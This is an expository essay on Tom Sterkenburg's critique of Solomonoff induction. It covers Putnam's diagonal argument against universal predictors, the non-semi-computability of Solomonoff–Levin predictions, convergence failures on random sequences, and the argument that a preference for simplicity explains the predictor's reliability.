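# Tom Sterkenburg's critique of Solomonoff induction

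## Solomonoff's predictor and the claim that it solves the problem of induction

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical rule for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and combines them into a probability for the next symbol. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970. Its advocates say it solves the problem of induction, the philosophical question of what justifies learning from experience. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg has argued for a decade that it does not, and that no other rule could.

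Sterkenburg leads a research group on the epistemology of machine learning at LMU Munich, according to the university's staff page *Dr. Tom Sterkenburg*, and did a doctorate at the University of Groningen and CWI, the Dutch national research centre for mathematics and computer science. Sterkenburg develops the critique in four works. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) attacks the idea that Solomonoff's predictor justifies a preference for simple theories. The doctoral thesis, *Universal Prediction* (2018), asks more broadly whether any prediction method could succeed everywhere, and argues that none could, according to CWI's announcement of its defence, *Sterkenburg argues universal method of prediction is impossible*. The journal paper *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2019) works out the impossibility argument, which goes back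 to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The survey chapter *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reviews the whole case with attention to modern machine learning.

All four rest on the view that any learning method a computer can carry out assumes something about which patterns in past data will continue. This inductive assumption makes the method work in some circumstances and fail in others. Machine-learning researchers know a version of this view as the "no free lunch" principle. Solomonoff's rule is interesting because it appears to be the exception.

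### Hume's problem as a game of prediction

David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that all reasoning from past to future depends on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. We cannot prove this assumption by logic, since nature could change its course tomorrow without contradiction. We cannot support it from experience either, since arguing that the future will resemble the past because it has so far relies on the same assumption.

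Nelson Goodman added a second difficulty in the twentieth century. Even if we grant that past patterns will continue, we still have to decide which ones. Sterkenburg gives the example of the sequence 010011000. If the blocks of equal symbols have lengths 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, the next symbol is 1. If the lengths double, as in 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, the next symbol is 0. The data fit both patterns perfectly, and infinitely many others.

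The standard Bayesian way to work around this is to list the hypotheses you are prepared to consider, give each a starting weight (the prior), and update the weights on the data using the rules of probability. The procedure is mechanical once you have a prior, but it doesn't determine which prior to start from. A hypothesis that starts with weight zero stays at zero whatever the data. The philosopher Colin Howson concluded that a Bayesian's answer to Hume and Goodman lies in the prior, which is left undefended, and Sterkenburg agrees. On this view, a Bayesian can justify an inference only relative to a prior.

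Sterkenburg makes the question precise by reducing it to a game. Nature produces a sequence of bits, one at a time. A predictor is a rule that takes the bits seen so far and gives a probability for the next one before it is revealed. This setting leaves out a good deal of science, such as designing experiments or looking for explanations, but advocates of Solomonoff's predictor accept it too. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that any problem of inductive inference can be recast as predicting how a sequence continues.

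The usual way to score a predictor is log loss. If the predictor gave probability $p$ to the bit that then appeared, its loss for that round is $-\log_2 p$. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, zero if the predictor was certain of the right bit, and infinite if it was certain of the wrong one.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example of a predictor. After $t$ bits of which $k$ were ones, it assigns probability $(k+1)/(t+2)$ to the next bit being a one. It learns how often ones occur but takes no account of their order. On the sequence 010101..., its probabilities settle around one half, so it keeps losing about a bit per round, even though the pattern is obvious by the sixth symbol.

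### Mixtures and the regret bound

If you don't know which predictor to trust, you can average them. A mixture gives each predictor $i$ on some list a positive weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Write $p_i(x)$ for the probability that predictor $i$ assigns to a whole sequence $x$, which is the product of its probabilities for the successive bits. The mixture assigns

$$m(x) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(x).$$

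After a sequence $x$, Solomonoff's predictor assigns probability $m(xb)/m(x)$ to the next bit being $b$, where $xb$ is $x$ followed by $b$. This is equivalent to using Bayes's rule after every bit to reweight the predictors that $m$ combines, according to how well they have done.

How much can averaging cost? Logarithms turn products into sums, so a predictor's total loss on $x$ is just $-\log_2 p_i(x)$. Regret is the difference between two predictors' total losses on the same data. No term in the sum above is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

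$$m(x) \ge w_i\, p_i(x).$$

Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

$$-\log_2 m(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 p_i(x) \;-\; \log_2 w_i.$$

The mixture's regret against predictor $i$ is therefore never more than $-\log_2 w_i$. For a predictor with weight $2^{-10}$, the total extra loss is at most 10 bits on any sequence of any length.

For example, suppose a mixture gives weight $2^{-10}$ to a predictor that is certain every bit is a 1, and the remaining weight to a predictor that always says fifty-fifty. Suppose also that every bit is in fact a 1. For the first few rounds the mixture predicts almost exactly as the fifty-fifty predictor does, and loses about one bit per round. After ten ones the two predictors have roughly equal weight, and the mixture gives the next 1 a probability of about 3/4. After twenty ones it gives about 0.9995. The total loss approaches 10 bits but never exceeds it.

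The bound is attractive because its proof assumes nothing about where the data come from. But it only compares the mixture with the predictors on the list. If all of them predict some sequence very badly, the mixture may too, and the bound gives no guarantee relative to predictors that are not on the list. Its value therefore depends on which predictors are listed, and Solomonoff proposed, roughly, to include every predictor.

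### Solomonoff's rule

Take a universal machine $U$, a computer that can run every other computer's programs. This one reads a stream of input bits and writes a stream of output bits, never erasing what it has written. Feed it random input by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Solomonoff's rule assigns to a data sequence $x$ the probability that $U$'s output begins with $x$. As Sterkenburg writes it in the 2016 paper,

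$$Q_U(x) = \sum_{\rho \in D_U(x)} 2^{-|\rho|}.$$

Here $|\rho|$ is the length of the input $\rho$, and $2^{-|\rho|}$ is the chance of tossing exactly that input. The set $D_U(x)$ contains every input that makes $U$ write out $x$ (and possibly more) but would fail to do so if you cut off its last bit. That restriction prevents double counting. The set includes long inputs as well as the shortest one, but a long input adds much less to $Q_U(x)$. The Solomonoff–Levin predictor assigns probability $Q_U(xb)/Q_U(x)$ to $b$ being the next bit after $x$.

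Suppose some 20-bit input makes $U$ print 010101... forever. Because of that input, the predictor assigns every initial stretch of the alternating sequence a probability of at least $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. Fair coin tosses would produce the first thousand bits with probability $2^{-1000}$. The predictor's total log loss on the infinite sequence is therefore at most 20 bits, while that of Laplace's rule grows without limit.

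The rule is equivalent to a mixture. $U$ can imitate any other machine once it has read a code for that machine. If the code is $k$ bits long, random input begins with it with probability $2^{-k}$, and from then on $U$ behaves as the other machine would on random input. So every machine's way of turning random input into data has a weight of at least $2^{-k}$ in the mixture, and the regret bound still applies, with a maximum extra loss of $k$ bits.

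Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an explainer written for people interested in AI alignment, has a vivid way of putting this. Somewhere in the mixture is an exact copy of you, staring at the same string of bits and trying to guess the next one. The copy starts with a tiny weight because you are complicated, but the weight isn't zero, and so the theorem limits how far you could ever get ahead of the rule. (This takes for granted that a program could copy you.)

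Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the two possible next bits can add up to less than 1, which makes $Q_U$ a semi-measure. There are infinitely many universal machines, each with a different predictor, and no program can compute the predictions exactly.

The central theorem about the rule concerns convergence to the truth. Sterkenburg credits it to a 1978 paper by Solomonoff. Suppose that a random source $S^*$ really does generate the data, and compare the Solomonoff–Levin predictor with an ideal forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The theorem bounds the expected extra loss, added up over all rounds:

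$$R(S^*, Q_U) \le -\log_2 W_U(S^*),$$

where the weight $W_U(S^*)$ is larger the more briefly $U$ can encode the source. An infinite series of extra losses can only have a finite total if the losses shrink towards zero, so the predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1.

The one condition is that the source must be effective, Sterkenburg's word for semi-computable. This means that some program can approximate its probabilities from below, though one may never be able to tell how close the approximation is. A predictor is universally reliable if it converges in this way for every computable source. The Solomonoff–Levin predictor qualifies because every computable source is effective.

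*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a version of the theorem that it dates to 1964. In this version, the expected sum of squared errors is at most $K \ln 2$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the source. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the sum is at most 693, so the expected number of rounds in which the predicted probability of a 1 is off by more than 0.1 is below 70,000. That is a small share of a billion rounds but a large share of a hundred thousand, and the theorem does not specify when these errors occur.

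Sterkenburg accepts the theorem and calls this a fairly strong kind of convergence. He adds that it is less surprising given that there are only countably many effective sources. Convergence results usually have to cover uncountably many hypotheses, too many for each to have a positive weight.

### The advocates' case

Advocates of Solomonoff's rule think its authority comes from combining two old maxims that seem to conflict. The first, which they trace to Epicurus, is to keep every hypothesis that fits the data. The second, Occam's razor, is to prefer simple hypotheses. Solomonoff's rule keeps all the programs that fit the data and gives the shorter ones more weight. Bayes's rule then updates the weights as new data arrive.

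On the first maxim, the class of hypotheses is about as broad as it could be. Sterkenburg quotes Rathmanner and Hutter's claim that the class of computable probability distributions "includes essentially any conceivable natural environment". They compare the rule's role in inductive reasoning to that of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory in mathematics, as a single framework in which you can state everything else.

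Grau-Moya and colleagues illustrate how quickly Solomonoff's rule learns with a program, such as a fluid simulation, that generates an endless stream of data and whose shortest version is $N$ bits long. They write that the rule will make fewer than $N$ errors and then predict the stream perfectly. Suppose the rule always bets on the likelier bit. Each wrong bet then eliminates programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. The weight of the correct program never falls below $2^{-N}$, so this can happen only about $N$ times. If the simulation's program is millions of bits long, the rule could still make millions of errors, but these would be a vanishing fraction of an infinite stream.

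The boldest part of the case is the claim that the prior is objective. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, a theoretical agent built on Solomonoff's rule, has argued for this at most length. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) describes Solomonoff's proposal as a "rigorous, essentially unique, formal, and universal solution" to the problem of choosing hypotheses and a prior. Hutter considers a prior objective if it follows from rational principles and everyone without relevant extra knowledge ought to adopt it.

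The traditional candidate for a prior spreads belief evenly over the possibilities. But an even spread over a coin's bias $\theta$ is an uneven spread over $\sqrt{\theta}$, and no rule determines which of the two should be even. Hutter's universal prior instead gives a hypothesis $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that specifies it. If a short program can carry out a redescription of the problem, the redescription changes these weights by at most a constant factor. Hutter also shows that no other prior with a short program improves on the resulting error bound by more than a constant.

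The prior also handles the classic problem of how evidence can confirm a universal generalization. Suppose you have seen 1,000 ravens, all black. Laplace's rule makes the next one very probably black, but it gives only about one chance in a thousand that the next million all are. It gives probability zero to the hypothesis that every raven in an endless supply is black, and no amount of evidence can raise that probability, which is not how scientists reason. Under Solomonoff's rule, "all black" is the output of a short program, so it has a positive prior weight, and its probability approaches 1 as black ravens accumulate.

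This is an advantage over Laplace. But Hutter's own calculation shows that you can get the same effect by setting aside half of your prior for "all black" and spreading the rest evenly. The universal prior sets aside some probability for every computable hypothesis, so nobody has to decide in advance which ones to favour.

Advocates make claims of varying strength for Solomonoff's predictor. In his 1964 paper, as quoted in the thesis, Solomonoff aimed at a method "optimum with respect to all other conceivable models". In a 2009 abstract in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he called the rule "an extremely powerful method of inductive inference" and denied that its incomputability was an obstacle to practical use. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who wrote the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, say that it "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction,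 a line Sterkenburg quotes at the start of the 2026 chapter.

According to Rathmanner and Hutter, it can be argued that "the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference is solved". Grau-Moya and colleagues, Hutter among them, say in a footnote that Solomonoff's rule "arguably solved the century-old induction problem". In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) called the rule a "promising universal solution" but conceded that the case for it was probably not yet enough to convince the scientific world. He added that working through the remaining problems "might even discover some catch in Solomonoff's theory".

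## Can any predictor be as good as every other?

Solomonoff wanted a mixture that includes every predictor. In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper came out, Hilary Putnam published a proof that is an obstacle to this. Putnam was criticizing the inductive logic of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, but his proof applies to any predictor that a computer could run.

### Putnam's argument against Carnap

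Carnap wanted a logic of evidence, comparable to deductive logic, that would give the degree to which a body of evidence confirms a hypothesis, as a number between 0 and 1. A rational person with only that evidence ought to believe the hypothesis to exactly that degree. If the hypothesis is about the next observation in a series, the system works as a predictor. Putnam argued that if there were one correct degree of confirmation, a machine that followed it would be a "cleverest possible learning machine". He found this incredible, because it would mean that "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)".

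In the 2019 paper, Sterkenburg reduces Putnam's argument to two conditions on a predictor. First, it should learn every computable pattern, meaning that if some program could generate the data, the predictor's probability for the correct next bit should eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there. Putnam thought that working scientists would discover any such pattern sooner or later, so a faithful reconstruction of their reasoning must too. Second, the predictor should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it.

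No predictor meets both conditions. Take any computable predictor and build a sequence against it. At each step, work out its probabilities for the next bit and write down a bit to which it gives at most 1/2, choosing 1 if there is a tie. Such a bit always exists because the two probabilities add up to at most 1. This recipe is mechanical, so the resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. (If you can only calculate the probabilities approximately, picking a bit with a probability of at most 0.51 does the same job.)

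Laplace's rule of succession shows how this works. It gives a 1 the probability $(k+1)/(t+2)$ after $t$ bits with $k$ ones.

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit we write down | Probability it had | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 1.32 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 | 1.22 |

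The recipe produces 101010..., and Laplace's rule loses at least one bit on every step. After a thousand steps it has lost about 1,005 bits, compared with 1,000 for a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 to each outcome and zero for one that predicts the alternation with certainty.

Averaging Laplace's rule equally with the predictor that is certain of 101010... does not solve the problem. The mixture gives a first 1 a probability of 3/4, so the recipe starts with 0. This eliminates the alternation predictor and leaves only Laplace's rule. The full sequence is then 0110101010..., another simple pattern that the mixture never learns. Adding this pattern to the mixture does not help either, because the recipe then produces another pattern that the new mixture never learns.

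Carnap rejected the first condition. He pointed out that his published systems did not assume that observations come in any order. For future systems that did, he would consider only laws of "finite span", in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. This rules out Putnam's example of a law under which the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap said no physicist would take such a law seriously, while Putnam thought that ordinary scientific methods could establish it. Carnap's restriction doesn't help Laplace's rule, because it still allows alternating sequences, in which each bit depends only on the one before. Solomonoff could not use the restriction either, because he wanted to extrapolate ordered sequences and detect every computable regularity in them.

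Putnam also believed that a different kind of method could meet both conditions. Scientists propose hypotheses over time and always use the first one in line that fits the data. If someone proposes the true hypothesis, this method will eventually settle on it. But the method depends on a supply of hypotheses from outside. In the thesis, Sterkenburg builds on work by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour to reply that no program can generate a supply containing every computable hypothesis. A Bayesian who had such a supply would do just as well. Once you specify where the hypotheses come from, you have a fixed predictor again, and Putnam's recipe defeats it if it is computable. The argument therefore applies to science as it does to Carnap's logic, so either there are computable patterns that science could never discover or science is not a computable process.

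### Matching every method instead of every world

Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be computable. Whether this disqualifies it as a universal predictor depends on what we want from one.

One aim is reliability, which means converging to the truth whatever the source of the data. The Solomonoff–Levin predictor is reliable for computable sources, so its reliability in general depends on showing that the world contains no others. The Church–Turing thesis, the widely accepted claim that Turing machines can carry out any step-by-step procedure, doesn't show this, because it concerns what people and machines can calculate by following rules, and natural processes may not work that way. Even the ordinary statistical model of a biased coin allows the bias to be any real number between 0 and 1, and almost all of those numbers are uncomputable.

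The other aim is optimality, which means doing about as well as any other method could. A restriction to computable methods looks much more reasonable here. The statistician Schervish remarked in 1985 that nature may not share the computability restrictions that statisticians work under. But a computer could follow any forecasting method we can write down as instructions, so a predictor that matched every computable method would match every method we could use. If it failed on some sequence, all our other methods would fail there too.

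(The thesis raises a playful doubt about this. During the 2010 football World Cup an octopus called Paul picked winners by moving to one of two food containers. It isn't obvious that Paul was a computable method, or a method at all. Sterkenburg sets such cases aside.)

The idea resembles Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction from the 1930s. Reichenbach accepted that we cannot prove induction will succeed, but thought we could show that it will succeed if any method can. He compared us to a blind man lost in the mountains, feeling for a path with a stick. The man doesn't know where the path leads, but if there is a way out, he will find it by following the path. Reichenbach's own method was to take the observed frequency of an outcome as the estimate of its long-run frequency. This method will find the long-run frequency if one exists, and no method can find it otherwise.

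That argument fails because a sequence can have no long-run frequency and still be perfectly predictable. One example is a sequence of alternating runs of 0s and 1s, each twice as long as the last: 0, 11, 0000, 11111111 and so on. The share of 1s keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, but anyone who knows the rule can predict every bit. A mixture over all computable predictors would learn to predict this sequence, since it includes the predictor that follows the rule.

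Optimality here has to mean bounded regret. In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg notes that a mixture cannot in general meet the stronger requirement that its probabilities converge to the correct bits on every sequence where some predictor on the list converges to them. For instance, any two Solomonoff–Levin predictors have bounded regret relative to each other, but on some sequences their predictions never converge to each other. Regret is a running total, so a mixture can keep disagreeing with a predictor if its gains in some rounds offset its losses in others.

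In 2016 Sterkenburg still found this Reichenbach-style reading promising. It also requires that the predictor that matches all our methods count as one of them. Putnam's argument rules this out if "our methods" means the computable predictors.

### Levin's larger class

Researchers in the theory of computation had already got around a similar obstacle. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that give an answer for every whole number, as $f_1, f_2, f_3$ and so on. The function $g(n) = f_n(n) + 1$ would also be computable and always give an answer, but it would differ from each $f_n$ at input $n$, so no such list can exist. If the list also includes programs that run forever on some inputs, $f_n(n)$ may have no value. Then $g(n)$ has no value either, and $g$ no longer has to differ from $f_n$. A program can list this larger class, which is why universal machines exist.

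Levin's framework does the same with probabilities. It admits all semi-computable semi-measures, which are the probability assignments you get by feeding random bits to any machine that reads and writes a stream. This class is larger than that of the computable measures, whose values a program can calculate to any accuracy and whose probabilities for the two possible next bits add up correctly.

We can approximate $Q_U(x)$ by running the universal machine $U$ on more and more inputs for more and more steps. Whenever a new input makes $U$ write $x$, we add the probability of getting that input by coin tosses. The total never decreases, and it approaches the true value. But we never know how close it is, because another short input may still make $U$ write $x$. Some inputs make $U$ write $x$ and then stop, so $Q_U(x0)$ and $Q_U(x1)$ can sum to less than $Q_U(x)$. For example, they might be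 0.08 and 0.10 while $Q_U(x)$ is 0.20, with the remaining 0.02 coming from inputs that stop after $x$.

In return for these oddities we get a class that contains a member dominating all the others. A program can list all the machines, and a suitably weighted average of their semi-measures is again semi-computable, because a sum of rising approximations also rises. For every semi-computable semi-measure $\nu$ there is a constant $c > 0$ such that

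$$Q_U(x) \ge c\,\nu(x) \quad \text{for every sequence } x.$$

The regret bound therefore holds against every predictor in the class.

This seems to be what the Reichenbach-style reading requires. Suppose a possible method is anything that a program can at least approximate from below. The Solomonoff–Levin predictor would then match every possible method, and would apparently be one itself.

### Why the predictions fall outside the class

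But we predict with the ratio $Q_U(x1)/Q_U(x)$, and approximating both parts of a ratio from below doesn't approximate the ratio from below. Suppose the numerator is estimated at 0.10 so far and the denominator at 0.20, so the estimated probability of a 1 is 0.5. An input is then found that prints $x$ followed by a 0. It adds 0.05 to the denominator alone, and the estimate drops to 0.4. Later, an input that prints $x$ followed by a 1 adds 0.05 to both parts, and the estimate returns to 0.5. The estimates converge, so the prediction is limit-computable, but they can go up or down along the way, and a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

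Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that no procedure can approximate the predictions from below. Sterkenburg found a simpler proof using Putnam's original, more complicated construction.

Suppose that a program could approximate the predictions from below. If the probability of a 1 is above 1/2 at some point, the program will eventually confirm it. (It could never confirm that a probability is below 1/2, so the recipe that defeated Laplace's rule is not available here.) Start with a run of 1s and examine the predictions after one 1, two 1s, three 1s and so on, giving each some computing time in turn. The sequence 1111... is computable, so the predictor must learn it, and you will eventually find a run length after which the probability of another 1 is above 1/2. Stop the run there and write a 0. Then start another run of 1s and do the same. The sequence "this run, a 0, then 1s forever" is computable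 as well, so this search will also succeed. Repeating the procedure gives a sequence such as

$$1\ldots1\;0\;1\ldots1\;0\;1\ldots1\;0\ldots$$

A program generated this sequence, so the predictor should learn it. But the predictor gives every 0 a probability below 1/2, and 0s occur infinitely often, which contradicts the convergence theorem. The predictions therefore cannot be semi-computable. If the predictions are not semi-computable, the construction fails, because an estimate that rises above 1/2 may later fall back, so you never know when it is safe to write the 0.

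We could respond by counting every limit-computable predictor as a possible method. The class would then include the Solomonoff–Levin predictor, but that predictor would no longer be as good as every other member. A computer with an oracle that tells it whether any given program will halt can calculate any limit-computable prediction, so it can run Putnam's original recipe against any limit-computable predictor. The resulting sequence is itself limit-computable, and a predictor with that sequence built in predicts it without loss. A more powerful oracle lets in more predictors, but also makes the recipe more powerful. Sterkenburg concludes that the strategy fails at every level of the standard hierarchy of computability, a conclusion he had reached by January 2017, the date of a preprint of the Putnam paper. He wrote in his thesis that "Putnam was right" and that no definition gives a universal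 prediction method.

The regret bound still holds, so the Solomonoff–Levin predictor matches every computable predictor, up to a constant, on every sequence. But it no longer counts as a method that competes with them on equal terms. To issue a prediction, you would have to stop the approximation. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's recipe yields a sequence on which it fails. If no program could make that decision, you have no procedure to follow.

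### Possible ways out

An advocate might give up the claim of optimality and defend only the predictor's reliability, since it still converges to the truth for every computable source, whether or not anyone can compute the predictor. In the 2026 chapter Sterkenburg replies that if computability no longer matters, we can use a simpler definition and average all the computable measures directly, as Solomonoff suggested in one of his 1964 proposals. This mixture is uncomputable too, but its probabilities add up to 1. Using it means assuming that the data come from a computable source, which is easier to make sense of than an assumption about semi-computable semi-measures. Levin's more complicated construction was therefore justified only as long as it seemed to provide a predictor that was also a method. Defending reliability alone also brings back the assumption about the world that the Reichenbach-style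 reading was meant to avoid.

Another defence is that the definition is the best available compromise between Putnam's conditions, since it learns every computable pattern and comes close to being computable. Sterkenburg answers that one could equally call it unsatisfying on both counts. If the conditions are requirements, nothing meets them. An advocate can insist that they are merely desirable, which would make a compromise acceptable. But calling this compromise the best requires a way to weigh gains in computability against losses in coverage, which the proofs don't provide.

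Others have tried to interpret the missing probability, so that semi-measures look less like a technical device. Sterkenburg cites a 2016 paper by Martin, Everitt and Hutter on death in universal artificial intelligence, and a 2026 paper by Wyeth and Hutter on value under ignorance. The missing probability could be the chance that the data stop because the agent dies or the universe ends. Sterkenburg objects that advocates also say any problem can be recast as predicting a sequence of bits. If so, the bits could also encode the end of the data, and no probability would need to go missing.

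Solomonoff's more direct remedy was to rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. The rescaled measure is only limit-computable, so Sterkenburg asks why we should prefer it to a mixture of all limit-computable measures. An interpretation of semi-measures would explain what $Q_U$ means, but the proof about runs of 1s would still apply to its predictions.

### Random sequences on which convergence fails

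The appeal to reliability rests on the convergence theorem, which guarantees convergence only with probability 1 and so allows exceptions. In 2007 Hutter and Muchnik showed that some universal semi-measure fails to converge to 1/2 on some typical sequence of fair coin tosses. A sequence is typical in this sense, called Martin-Löf random, if it passes every statistical test of a certain kind that a program could carry out. In 2015 Lattimore and Hutter showed that every universal mixture fails on some such sequence, where failure means that the probability of at least one of the two possible next bits does not converge to 1/2.

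Saarinen's master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (2025), extends both results from fair coins to any computable source that always gives each possible next bit a probability between some fixed $\epsilon > 0$ and $1-\epsilon$. For each such source, some universal semi-measure fails to converge on a sequence that is random for that source. Every universal mixture also has a random sequence on which its probabilities for the two possible bits don't both converge.

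Saarinen builds the sequence by comparing the universal semi-measure $M$ with the true source $\mu$. The next bit is a 0 if $M$ gives the sequence extended by a 0 no more probability than $\mu$ does, and a 1 otherwise. $M$'s probability for the whole sequence so far therefore never exceeds $\mu$'s, which makes the sequence random for $\mu$. In the result about mixtures, the failure occurs because $M$'s probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1 by at least a fixed amount at infinitely many points, while the true ones always add up to 1.

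None of this contradicts the convergence theorem, which guarantees only that the sequences on which convergence fails have a combined probability of zero. Such sequences can still exist, just as a fair coin has probability zero of producing any particular infinite sequence, including the one it actually produces. A random sequence can be one of these exceptions because Martin-Löf's tests exclude only those that a program can enclose in sets of ever smaller probability. $M$ is not computable, so the tests miss some of its failures.

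Saarinen thinks the failures of convergence make it less likely that Solomonoff's predictor is optimal in Sterkenburg's sense. That seems too strong if optimality means bounded regret. On the sequence Saarinen constructs, $M$'s probability never exceeds $\mu$'s and never falls below a fixed fraction of it. Their total losses therefore stay within a constant of each other, even though their predictions don't converge. Sterkenburg has a separate argument against optimality that doesn't depend on these sequences.

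Saarinen also proposes a looser, practical standard, under which a method is optimal if it does not do much worse than any other on a wide range of real tasks. He calls the troublesome sequences adversarial because their construction depends on the predictor they defeat. He suggests that approximations to Solomonoff's predictor might do well where nobody chooses the data to fool them. He doesn't define the standard formally or test it.

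## What the predictor assumes, and whether simplicity explains its success

In the 2016 paper, Sterkenburg reconstructs and rejects the argument that Solomonoff's predictor converges to the truth because it prefers simplicity. The predictor does give more weight to shorter programs, and it converges for every computable source even if it is not universally optimal. If its preference for simplicity explained this convergence, Occam's razor would be a theorem and not just a rule of thumb.

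### The argument for Occam's razor

Simple hypotheses are easier to state and test, which is a practical reason to prefer them. Many people also believe simple hypotheses are more likely to lead to the truth. To defend this stronger claim, you need a way to measure simplicity and a reason to think simplicity and truth are correlated.

Kolmogorov complexity seems to provide the measure. The complexity of a sequence $x$ is the length of the shortest input that makes the universal machine $U$ write it:

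$$K_U(x) = \min\{|\rho| : \rho \in D_U(x)\}.$$

A million alternating bits have low complexity because a short program prints them. Most sequences have no such program. Fewer than $2^{n-19}$ programs are at most $n-20$ bits long, so fewer than one in 500,000 sequences of length $n$ can have a program that is 20 or more bits shorter than the sequence itself. Sterkenburg quotes a passage from Li and Vitányi's textbook that calls low Kolmogorov complexity an "objective and absolute definition of 'simplicity'".

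The shortest input alone contributes $2^{-K_U(x)}$ to $Q_U(x)$, so compressible sequences get relatively high probabilities. The predictor therefore tends to favour whichever next bit makes the whole sequence more compressible. (The match is not exact, since a sequence with many long descriptions can also have a high probability.)

The argument is that Solomonoff–Levin predictors favour compressible data and are reliable in essentially every case, so predictors that favour compressible data are reliable in essentially every case. Li and Vitányi come close to this when they write that compression is "almost always the best strategy" for Solomonoff-style prediction.

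### Restating the argument in Bayesian terms

"Essentially every case" here means every case in which the source is effective, so that some program can approximate its probabilities from below. To show how much depends on this condition, Sterkenburg uses a theorem that Wood, Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013:

$$\{Q_U\}_U = \Big\{\sum_i W(i)\,\nu_i\Big\}_W.$$

On the left, $U$ ranges over all universal machines. On the right, the $\nu_i$ are all the effective sources, and $W$ ranges over the effective priors that give each source a positive weight. Every machine's predictor is a mixture of the sources weighted by such a prior, and for every such prior there is a universal machine that produces exactly the same probabilities as the mixture. Choosing a machine therefore amounts to choosing a prior.

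Wood and his co-authors considered this a minor improvement on the known result that the two kinds of predictor agree up to constant factors. Sterkenburg thinks it matters a great deal for philosophy, and compares it to a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti proved that any predictor that ignores the order of the data, such as Laplace's rule, is equivalent to a mixture over coins of unknown bias. He concluded that we could stop talking about unknown biases and talk only about our own judgments. We can also draw the opposite lesson, that someone who ignores order is in effect assuming that the data behave like tosses of a single coin. This is why Laplace's rule never learns the pattern 010101.... In the same way, someone who uses a Solomonoff–Levin predictor is assuming that the source is effective.

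Substituting this into the argument gives:

| | Original version | Bayesian version |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | Solomonoff–Levin predictors favour compressible data. | Mixtures over effective sources assume that the source is effective. |
| Second premise | They are reliable in essentially every case. | They are reliable if the source is effective. |
| Conclusion | Predictors that favour compressible data are reliable in essentially every case. | Predictors that assume effectiveness are reliable if the source is effective. |

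Sterkenburg writes, "We got out what we put in, after all." The new conclusion is true, but a similar one holds for every Bayesian mixture over a countable list of hypotheses. If the true source is on the list, the mixture converges to its probabilities, whatever else the list contains and however the prior distributes the weight.

For example, one can start with a mixture over all effective sources and rearrange the weights of the first million so that the most complicated of them gets the most weight and the simplest gets the least. The mixture is still reliable. The theorem of Wood and his co-authors implies that it is also a Solomonoff–Levin predictor for some machine, on which the formerly complicated sources have short codes.

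Sterkenburg points out in the thesis that a predictor can also be reliable without being a Solomonoff–Levin predictor. One such predictor gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each for the first million rounds, and only then uses the data it has seen. So the preference for compressible data isn't necessary for reliability either.

A preference for short programs speeds up learning only if the sources we meet have short programs on the machine we chose. The bound on the total extra loss is tighter for sources with shorter codes, and an advocate could argue from this that simplicity explains the speed of learning. But any mixture learns faster when its prior favours the true source. Every prior over infinitely many hypotheses must also give most of them tiny weights, because at most a thousand can have a weight of 1/1000 or more.

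According to the thesis, advocates have one way left to defend the argument. A valid proof can be illuminating even though its premises already contain its conclusion. If compressibility were a natural measure of simplicity, the theorem would still link two ideas that look quite different. But we would have to assume that the world is simple in the same sense, and a justification of Occam's razor was supposed to avoid that assumption.

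### Do short descriptions matter?

The link between probability and short descriptions depends on feeding the machine fair coin tosses, which make every 10-bit input less probable than every 4-bit input. If the coin instead landed on 1 nine times out of ten, the probability of an input of ten 1s would be about 0.35, while that of an input of four 0s would be 0.0001.

In *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (2017), Sterkenburg proved that replacing the fair coin tosses with biased ones does not change the resulting class of predictors. For every universal machine fed with fair tosses, there is a universal machine fed with biased tosses that gives exactly the same probabilities for the output. The same holds for any computable source of random input that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability.

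Sterkenburg concludes that the appeal to short descriptions may reflect only one of many ways to define the predictors. He makes the same point about the principle of indifference, the rule that we should spread probability evenly when we have no reason to favour any possibility. Solomonoff used this principle to justify giving equal probability to inputs of equal length.

The usual description still applies, since every Solomonoff–Levin predictor can be defined in terms of fair coin tosses and short programs, and an advocate may find that definition the most natural. But the predictors are reliable because they give every effective source a positive weight, however we define them. In the thesis, Sterkenburg describes the case for a natural notion of simplicity as inconclusive.

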